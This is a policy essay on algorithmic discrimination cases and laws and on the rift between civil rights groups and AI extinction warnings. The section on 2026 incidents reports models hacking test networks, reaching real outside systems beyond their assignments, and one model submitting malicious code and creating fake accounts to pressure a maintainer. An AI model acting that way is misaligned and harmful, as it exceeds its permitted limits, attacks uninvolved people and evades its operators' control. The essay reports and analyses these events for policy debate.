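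The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the formula the state had to reveal to the lawyers. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about six pages long. For toileting, for example, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software assigned each answer a dollar amount, which it added to or subtracted from a starting figure. One woman's figure started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of where she lived. Further adjustments produced a limit on what the state would spend on her care that year.

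The data behind those dollar amounts were badly flawed. Idaho started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The state built the formula from the 733 records its software could use, about a fifth of the original set. The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently counting from what was left after the first cut. Idaho argued that the sample was still statistically significant. That argument would be reasonable if the records were missing at random, but the state's own analyst found the region around Caldwell substantially underrepresented.

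Idaho officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people, too little. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had never done it. The state had once let staff reconsider the software's figure, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed before the state abolished that step. People presumably asked for a review when the amount seemed wrong, so 62 percent is not the formula's error rate, but it shows how much the human check mattered. The remaining appeal depended on a "health and safety" standard that nobody had defined in writing, and almost 39 percent of participants had no guardian to help them with it.

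The judge held that a formula this unreliable deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily and so violated their right to due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to fix the formula and test it regularly. He did not rule on disparate impact, and nobody had to prove that one protected group did worse than another, though advocates often cite *K.W.* as a discrimination case. Its more basic lesson is that an agency may not cut someone's benefits using a formula it cannot explain or test.

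The participants won their case, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state has yet to put a fair system in place. An earlier injunction had restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's 2014 announcement *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, and a 2016 settlement promised a replacement formula. In 2023 a judge barred Idaho from keeping secret the manual for a tool it was considering, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

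### Facebook's advertising tools

Facebook used to let advertisers choose who would not see their job and housing ads. Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, bought housing ads that excluded African Americans and Jews, and found job ads from well-known companies that excluded people by age and gender. Five legal actions followed. In one, the ACLU represented several women and a union, the Communications Workers of America, over sex discrimination in job ads.

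Facebook settled all five in March 2019 for nearly $5 million in total, as Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019) reported. The terms addressed proxies for protected traits as well as open exclusion. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit had to use a separate portal where they could not target people by age, gender or zip code. Any area they chose had to extend at least 15 miles, so that they couldn't single out a white neighborhood. Facebook also agreed that for these ads its Lookalike Audience tool, which found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, would ignore gender, age, religious views, zip codes and membership in Facebook groups.

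But Facebook's software still chose which eligible users saw each ad, based on how likely they seemed to respond. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads without targeting by sex or race. Facebook showed some of their ads for lumber jobs to audiences that were more than 90 percent male, and ads for supermarket cashiers to audiences that were 85 percent female. Some of the same researchers then tested the replacement for Lookalike Audience, which no longer used the forbidden details, and found its audiences nearly as skewed as before.

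Nine days after the settlement, the federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination. The ACLU (2019) responded that the settlement would address many of the practices in the charge. But the settlement didn't cover how Facebook delivered ads. The government's case did not end until 2022, when Facebook's parent company agreed to drop the replacement tool and build a system to reduce disparities in who saw housing ads.

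### An automated job interview

The ACLU's 2025 complaint in Colorado concerns a chain of systems, each of which can add to the errors of the one before. A Deaf, Indigenous woman, whom the filing calls D.K., had worked five tax seasons for the software company Intuit and received bonuses every year. In 2024 she applied to become a seasonal manager and had to record answers to an automated interview made by HireVue. Parts of the spoken instructions had no subtitles, so she asked for captions typed by a human, which Intuit did not provide. She didn't get the job, and the written feedback advised her to "practice active listening."

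According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), HireVue's platform can turn speech into text, have a language model interpret the text and feed the result to a third system that scores the applicant. The complaint cites a study in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. A language model working from such a transcript would be interpreting sentences the applicant never said. D.K. had a similar problem earlier at Intuit, when software marked her down for departing from a customer-service script even though she was following it, and the company responded by taking her off the phones.

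Both companies rejected these allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in this interview. If that is right, the theory about the transcript is wrong, but the claim about captions would still stand, because disability law requires reasonable accommodation whatever technology is involved. The four-fifths rule is also of limited use in a case like this, because few employers interview enough deaf applicants for one job to calculate a meaningful pass rate. This kind of harm is therefore more likely to come to light through one person's complaint than through statistics.

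### The Toronto Declaration and the trouble with audits

Lawsuits like these come after someone has lost a job or a benefit. Access Now and Amnesty International drafted the Toronto Declaration to set out what governments and companies should do beforehand. They published it in May 2018 at RightsCon, Access Now's conference. The declaration applies existing human rights law to machine learning, though it has no legal force of its own. It is based on the principle that states must protect people from discrimination by private companies as well as by officials.

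The declaration asks governments to disclose where they use machine learning, to assess its effects before and during use, and to put it under independent oversight. It says they should avoid systems that are too opaque for anyone to be held accountable, and never use such systems where the risk to rights is high. It asks companies to look for discriminatory outcomes, act on what they find, and publish what they did. Companies should also submit systems with a significant risk of abuse to outside auditors, and should not deploy a system in a setting where they can't reduce the risk enough. People who are harmed must be able to get a remedy. Access Now has therefore favored checks before deployment since 2018, with the strictness depending on the use.

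Bias audits are the weak point in New York City's rules on automated hiring. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to commission a yearly audit of their automated hiring tools and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The rest may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. The state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement. City officials had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

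Even an honest audit can miss discrimination. New York's law requires pass rates by sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so a tool that fails deaf applicants could satisfy it every year. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the hospital software because it had patients' medical records and could compare the scores with how sick the patients were. An auditor with only the scores could not have found it. These limits are a good reason not to treat an audit as proof of fairness, but testing is still worth doing. The Facebook settlement let the plaintiffs test the advertising platform themselves, and outsiders with some access of their own uncovered most of what is known about its flaws.

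### Biased people and conflicting measures

Defenders of automated decisions point out that people discriminate too, and research supports this. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Software may discriminate less. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants without increasing the number who miss court, and also reduce racial disparities.

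That is a strong argument against banning such software outright, but a much weaker one against requiring tests, since testing is how anyone would learn whether a particular product does better than the people it replaces. Software can also spread errors more widely. A prejudiced manager affects one office, and a rejected applicant can try another, but hundreds of employers may buy the same screening tool.

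Another objection, a mathematical one, is that a score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the score had labeled 45 percent of Black defendants high-risk but only 23 percent of white ones. The vendor replied, also correctly, that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race.

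Imagine a score applied to two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group A 500 will be rearrested, and in group B 200. In both groups the score catches 70 percent of those people, and 70 percent of the defendants it flags are rearrested. In group A it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30 percent of the 500 who stay out of trouble. In group B it flags 200, 60 of them wrongly, which is 7.5 percent of 800. Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), gives the general relation:

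false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group who are rearrested, v is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and s is the share of rearrested people who were flagged. If p differs between groups while v and s are equal, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the score predicts perfectly.

A legislature that tells companies to be "fair" without choosing a measure therefore leaves that difficult choice to them. But the conflict between measures doesn't excuse every disparity. Idaho failed to check its records, which it could have done without choosing between measures, and speech recognition that understands deaf applicants doesn't disadvantage hearing applicants.

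### Colorado's law and the federal retreat

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, and it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity.

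On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. It removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another digital rights group. The replacement mostly gives people a right to know and to object. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when automated decision-making technology materially influences an important decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Someone who gets a bad outcome must receive a plain explanation within 30 days and can ask for human review. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

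Under Colorado's law, an applicant in D.K.'s position would learn that software had helped to reject her, and a person would have to reconsider the decision. She could ask for wrong facts about her to be corrected, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that this right doesn't cover scores, predictions or opinions. The law also wouldn't require anyone to check beforehand whether the tool worked on deaf speakers. California's rules, which start the same day, go further in some cases by letting people opt out, but they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's also cover tools that assist it.

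Business still finds the new law too burdensome. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He also complained that the attorney general's promise to pursue only "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. That complaint is reasonable, and consumers could make it too.

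Meanwhile, the federal government was turning against disparate impact itself. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing it wherever they could. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, that the commission's reading of the disparate impact provisions was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the commission's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the commission had asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw them.

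The department has a point that an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by quietly passing more people from one group. But the statute also lets employers keep a test that the job requires, and many remedies, such as better data or a better target, don't involve treating anyone differently by race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former officials of the commission replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced both halves of Title VII together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Such an opinion doesn't bind courts. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that disparate impact liability will outlast the guidelines, so workers can still sue, though with less help from the government.

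The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025, would restore a firmer legal basis for disparate impact claims. It would prohibit disparate impact in important automated decisions and let individuals sue. Developers would need independent evaluations before and after deployment, but not a government permit. Congress has not passed the bill.

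### Waivers for AI test projects

By the summer of 2026 the groups were defending existing rules. The Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill that the House had passed in July 2025, had gained a section on "AI test projects" at financial companies, Section 509. The ACLU (2026) said that the section would let companies seek waivers from any rule of a financial regulator, including rules on privacy and civil rights. A lender testing AI might then not have to consider whether its model discriminated, or tell rejected applicants why it had turned them down, which would leave them in roughly the same position as the Idaho participants in 2011.

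Such schemes are known as regulatory sandboxes. Rules written for human loan officers may fit software badly, and a supervised trial can show which ones to change. The dispute was over whether the public would bear the risk. Nearly 80 groups signed a letter against the provision, which Americans for Financial Reform said would "rubber-stamp AI-driven discrimination." The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the provision another attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Jina John, the ACLU's senior policy counsel on AI, objected to using Americans as "guinea pigs" and said Congress should not be waiving protections just when AI leaders were warning of catastrophic risks.

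The bill failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, the day of the ACLU's statement. It needed 60 votes and lost 49–50, according to *Oppose the CLARITY Act* (2026), a page on the advocacy site 5 Calls. The ACLU deserves little credit for the defeat, because Senate Democrats' main complaint that week was that the bill would not stop President Trump from profiting from cryptocurrency. For the same reason, the vote is poor evidence of what senators think about AI waivers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's chief architect, said the effort was over until next year.

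## Why the groups distrust warnings of extinction

The catastrophic risks that Jina John mentioned in September 2026 have caused friction between AI companies and rights groups since May 30, 2023. That day, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

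Critics of extinction framing, which presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, tend to make four complaints together. They say that the risk is speculative, that talk of it draws attention away from harms already happening, that the warnings serve the companies issuing them, and that the people already harmed have no say in the discussion. One of these complaints can be right even if another is wrong. For example, a company can profit from a true warning, and a summit that excludes workers can still be discussing a real danger.

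### What the groups said in 2023

The human rights organization Amnesty International replied in June. In *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*, which first ran on Al Jazeera, two of its staff found a "double irony" in the statement, because the people warning about the end of civilization were building the technology and had the power to make it safer. Amnesty wanted them to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm a product may do, disclosing it and dealing with it. It also wanted them to consult marginalized communities while designing products, and noted that early versions of ChatGPT had suggested that Indigenous women were "worth" less than other people.

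Amnesty's staff complained that the signatories were asking the world to solve a problem they could start on themselves. The staff urged companies to act "before it's too late" and wrote that neither complacency nor cynicism was an option. They did not call extinction speculative or describe concern about it as a distraction.

EFF went much further in July 2023. Its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page briefing for Congress, rejects "the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe." A blog post from the same month, *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, makes all four complaints. In it, EFF wrote that it is "tempting (and correct)" to dismiss much of the alarm as moral panic or "self-interested hype," and linked the words "often hyperbolic tone" to a news report on the extinction statement. EFF said legislators should ask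 whether a harm is documented or speculative, and should not let headlines about the future distract them from predictive policing, facial recognition and biased decisions in housing and hiring. It added that many of the people affected "aren't at the table."

In autumn 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), published by the British campaign group Connected by Data, announced an open letter to him from more than 100 organizations. The group had coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. In the letter, which UNI Global Union quotes, the organizations objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules." They described the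 harms of AI as something millions of people feel "in the here and now."

The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* reports that Amnesty and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, signed the letter. The letter used the word "remote," which Amnesty had avoided in its own reply in June. The Open Rights Group belongs to EDRi, but a letter from one member doesn't commit the network, or Access Now, to a view on extinction.

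### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The best direct evidence concerns the complaint that extinction warnings distract from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about problems it already causes, such as bias, or about its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

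Participants who had read the doomsday headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but they worried no less than the others about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms. Participants in general worried more about those harms than about catastrophe.

A study can also find no effect because it is too small, but that is unlikely here. Suppose 1,000 people read each kind of headline. In units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

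√(2/1000) ≈ 0.045

A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in concern of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so any distraction that Hoes and Gilardi missed was probably slight.

Their experiments measured what people think right after reading a few headlines, though, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, a survey respondent can be very concerned about both extinction and hiring software, while a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. Hoes described the result carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

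People warning that AI could cause extinction did reach politicians. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile account of what it calls the AI panic, says they influenced both Congress and the EU. It is less clear what legislators would otherwise have done with the time they spent on these warnings.

The risk of extinction from AI was in the news throughout September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online, seven on data centers and, on September 30, 13 more on AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Employers may no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or fire people, and they may not put surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation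 AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

But the legislature had drafted and debated those bills before Coxon resigned, so they aren't evidence of what the alarm displaced. The 2027 session will provide better evidence of whether bills on hiring or surveillance do worse when legislators are also considering AI safety bills. By December Newsom was planning an executive order to highlight new safety bills, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*.

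Fear of extinction does not explain the gutting of Colorado's law, the biggest recent defeat for the groups' agenda. The law's opponents would probably have fought it even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. Concern about extinction could more plausibly displace the groups' concerns through a bargain in which Congress adopts a federal standard for frontier models and, in exchange, overrides state laws on hiring or lending software. Surveys of public concern would not measure this kind of displacement.

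The evidence that warnings of extinction divert money from the groups' work is also weak. In November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Funding for the kind of work the groups do was therefore growing while extinction was in the headlines. But nobody knows what those foundations would have given if extinction had received less attention, and most of them do not fund research on catastrophic risk.

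Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. They advise safety campaigners to talk more about harms in people's everyday lives, as the rights groups were already doing.

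### "Sci-fi scenarios"

On September 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up state oversight of AI, pursue independent safety audits and advance a "kill switch," an emergency shutoff for frontier models (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). The same day, EFF welcomed the order as a way for California to lead "a much-needed dialogue" and acknowledged that people feel "real anxiety" about AI (Alajaji, Noble et al., 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). EFF wrote that the most immediate concerns were harms happening now, not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence," and listed biased employment decisions first. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), which the statement links to, also covers landlords, courts, insurers and the police.

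The disagreement is over whether a danger that hasn't materialized deserves action now. Calling the danger "sci-fi" implies that it doesn't, without giving a reason. Taken literally, the contrast with current harms, such as biased hiring software, only ranks the harms by date, and nobody disputes that order.

EFF gave one reason for this distrust in 2023, when it wrote that police and prosecutors have long used hypothetical dangers to argue for weakening encryption. Civil liberties lawyers also remember similar arguments from after September 11, when Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat a one percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. The ACLU and EFF have spent much of the time since then fighting surveillance programs that officials defended with similar reasoning.

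The argument about extinction has a similar structure. Nobody can check an estimate that the chance is one in a thousand, but if it is right, the expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or eight million lives. That would justify a great deal of regulation, and a great deal of spying too.

Still, a rule that legislators should act only on documented harms would exclude extinction by definition, because nobody would be left to document it. The groups don't follow such a rule themselves. They oppose facial recognition partly because of what a future government could do with it, and in February 2018 EFF helped release a report on malicious uses of AI and how to mitigate them "in advance." A fairer question is whether there is evidence of danger short of a catastrophe, and by late 2026 there was quite a lot.

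### Mythos and the incidents of 2026

In June, EFF disputed that Anthropic's Mythos model was "so uniquely dangerous" that it needed controls of its own. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, saying it feared that people would use them to find and exploit flaws in software. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called this "hardly a new feat" for a large language model and argued that even if Mythos was a modest improvement, others were already closing the gap.

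This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. It works well against a control on one company's models, which the administration lifted after nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The argument has been a less reliable guide to how dangerous the models were.

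The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has them attack simulated company networks. To succeed, a model must not only find a flaw in a program but also get in, move from machine to machine and reach its target. In April 2026, an early version of Mythos became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for the newer of the two models was $168. The test favored the attackers, since the models' safeguards were off, no defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

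EFF was therefore right that Mythos wouldn't stay unique, but rival models caught up by becoming dangerous too. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. If ten models in a row are each 30 percent better than the last at breaking into networks, none stands out, but the tenth is about 14 times (1.3¹⁰) as good as the model before the first.

Hacking ability alone would make AI a tool for criminals and spies. Warnings about rogue AI also depend on models doing things that nobody wanted, and some have. Anthropic disclosed in September that a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. CalMatters' *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026) links the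 industry's new interest in guardrails to a cyberattack involving hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a reprint of the same piece, mentions the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The UK institute had its own incident during a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person.

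In fairness to EFF, its line about sci-fi scenarios came a week before the press reported the intrusions into government websites. But it came after Anthropic's fourth disclosure, and two days after a coalition of other advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter to the Senate.

None of these models was a superintelligence. Many of the incidents happened during tests, some of them hacking tests, in which the models went beyond the limits of the assignment. That is a serious failure of control, and the model's reasons matter little to a company whose server it attacked. But it is different from a model forming its own plan and resisting every attempt to stop it.

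For AI to cause human extinction, a model would have to be capable enough, it would have to have a goal its operators don't want, they would have to fail to stop it in time, and the consequences would have to kill everyone. Suppose someone at the start of 2026 gave the first condition a 50 percent chance, the second a 20 percent chance if the first was met, and the last two together a 1 percent chance if the first two were met.

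0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the year's evidence moves the first two figures to 90 and 60 percent, the answer becomes 0.0054, more than five times as high. Someone who accepts the same evidence but puts the last figure at 50 percent gets 0.27, which is 50 times higher still, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested that last figure. These inputs are made up, but published estimates of extinction risk have the same problem with the same figure.

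The word "speculative" no longer fits models that hack well and exceed their instructions, though it still reasonably describes any particular estimate of the chance of extinction. The groups and some of the people who issue the warnings would make stronger arguments if they distinguished what models already do from such estimates.

### Who gains from the warnings

Self-interest is a good reason to check a warning, but it is weak evidence that the warning is false. The 2023 statement's signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics who had shared the Turing Award for work that modern AI is built on. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely.

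Warnings could nonetheless serve a company by making its product sound powerful, and they may invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They can also shift attention from harms people might sue the company over today to harms nobody can sue over. Elon Musk, whose company xAI sued over Colorado's discrimination law, has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. He may well be sincere in both the lawsuit and the warnings, but it is easy to see why his concern about extinction would not reassure a civil rights lawyer in Colorado.

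In 2026 the warnings hurt the companies' own business, which weakens the theory that the warnings are marketing. Noble and McSherry complain that Anthropic had itself "contributed to public anxieties" by first describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. The government's export controls were based on the same fear, and Anthropic had to shut the models down. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

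According to a *New York Times* report that week, OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, but executives brushed the warnings aside so that releases wouldn't slip. If that is right, playing down the danger served the company's commercial interest.

Yet two events that month gave the groups' suspicion some support. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' talk of slowing down amounted to illegal coordination among competitors. Lau and colleagues report that on September 29 the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors, while binding bills stalled in Congress. The accord roughly matched the 2023 letter's warning that the makers of these systems would shape the rules.

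### Who is in the room

The complaint about exclusion has held up best of the four. It also depends least on how dangerous AI turns out to be, because someone who is sure that AI could kill everyone can still agree that warehouse workers should have a say in how governments respond.

The guests at the 2023 Bletchley summit were governments, leading AI companies, researchers and "a very few selected representatives from civil society," according to ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study present harms, had places. Unions fared worse, and Kate Bell of the TUC said in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that it shouldn't just be "tech bros and politicians" who decide the future of AI.

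Three years later, a president and company executives signed the White House accord. Newsom chose a broader group. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists three professors and a former product leader at Google and Twitter as advisers on his order. One professor, Alondra Nelson, had overseen the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt largely with discrimination and privacy, so the groups' concerns had an able advocate there. None of the four advisers came from a union or an organization of people harmed by automated decisions.

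The officials who ran Idaho's Medicaid formula saw nothing wrong with it, and its faults came out because the people whose budgets it had cut went to court. A panel that proposes independent verification of frontier models can decide whether the verifiers look for discrimination as well as hacking ability, and it is more likely to remember discrimination if someone taking part has been harmed by a bad score.

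### Accountability for both kinds of harm

Many people who worry about extinction deny that they are competing with the rights groups. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, cites the Hoes and Gilardi result as confirmation. It criticizes Hoes for announcing the study with the phrase "sci-fi doom," but argues that her evident distaste for extinction warnings suggests any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

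This view has practical support because some rules help with both kinds of harm. An auditor with access to a developer's records can look for both biased outputs and dangerous capabilities. A law that protects whistleblowers covers an engineer who discovers either. In the September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition demanded binding rules for both products that endanger users and "plausibly existential" risks.

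Safety advocates are right that the two causes help each other on audits and whistleblowers, but that doesn't give the rights groups a reason to support licensing. A license for frontier models would not have helped the deaf applicant at Intuit, whose complaint was unrelated to a model's ability to break into networks. Even on audits the overlap is limited, because a yearly bias audit won't reveal that a model leaves its test environment when it can.

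Some of the groups' language has changed. In 2023 EFF told Congress that it did not accept catastrophe as a reason for regulation. In June 2026 Noble and McSherry conceded that the "real cybersecurity risks" of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited rules, and in September EFF welcomed an order that proposed a kill switch. The concession covers only hacking. EFF's main page on AI still begins with "cutting through the hype," and there EFF describes AI as a set of general-purpose tools, which it wants to regulate according to who uses them and how.

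Other civil rights organizations have kept to their established subjects. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a September collection of essays from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, covers hiring, disability, data centers, immigration enforcement and voting. This choice of topics doesn't show whether its contributors think extinction is possible.

The ACLU's reference to "catastrophic risks" is a smaller change than it may appear, because Jina John attributed the warnings to AI leaders and did not say whether the ACLU believed them. Her argument against the Clarity Act's waivers doesn't depend on whether the warnings are true. If the leaders are right, Congress has less reason to exempt AI products from existing law, and if they are exaggerating, a borrower turned down by an experimental model still needs to know why.

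## The objection that licensing favors large companies and closed models

In its July 2023 framework for Congress, EFF predicted that an AI commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech." On this view, small businesses, researchers and others outside large corporations would struggle to get permission, which would protect the biggest companies from competition. This objection would hold even if the warnings of catastrophe were right.

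EFF wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and leave developers free to build general-purpose tools. It supported rules on uses in employment, housing and criminal justice, and thought a general privacy law would handle the misuse of personal data better than an AI law could. It opposed blanket limits on computing power, which it said would harm innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce. It also defended open source AI, partly because officials need independent experts to help oversee the industry and even regulators find closed systems hard to audit.

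EFF repeated the argument in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) urged the government not to rush into rules that would "consolidate the industry by locking out small innovators," because large companies can afford legal battles that startups and academics can't. One section is headed "AI Licensing," but it concerns the copyright licenses that some artists want developers to pay for when they train models on their work. EFF's blog post summarizing the comments uses the phrase in the same sense, so neither passage is evidence of what EFF thinks about government permits.

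EFF's plainest statement on permits came in June 2026, when Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that companies must be able to release new models "without the need to ask the government for permission." This argument differs somewhat from EFF's position in 2023, when it was worried about people who don't belong to a large corporation. The testimony defends the right to do frontier research, and it counts only five American companies at the frontier. Those five would benefit from a license that kept competitors out.

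Use-based regulation works best when the user is a business that regulators can find. An employer that buys hiring software can keep records, answer a complaint and pay damages. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network is already violating computer crime law, so another statute about the use of AI would add little. Use-based regulation also doesn't fit the 2026 incidents in which models attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, because no user chose that use. Licensing could address these cases, though it may still be a bad way to do so.

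### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Some licensing costs don't depend on the applicant's size. If the required safety tests, security review and legal work cost $5 million for any model, they would add 0.5 percent to a developer's $1 billion training budget, but 25 percent to a $20 million one.

Delay makes the difference larger. If the agency takes six months and the small developer spends $2 million a month on salaries and rent, waiting costs it another $12 million, which brings the license's total addition to the cost of training to 85 percent. The large developer may lose more in dollars, but it keeps earning money from its older models while it waits.

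A compute threshold changes this a great deal. Take a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and would cost about $139 million. The small developer can afford only a seventh of that computation and needs no license. The smallest developer that does need one pays $5 million on top of $139 million, or 3.6 percent. Most of EFF's objection disappears at that level, and so does much of its worry about enforcement, because 69 million chip-hours means about 32,000 chips running for three months, which is hard to hide.

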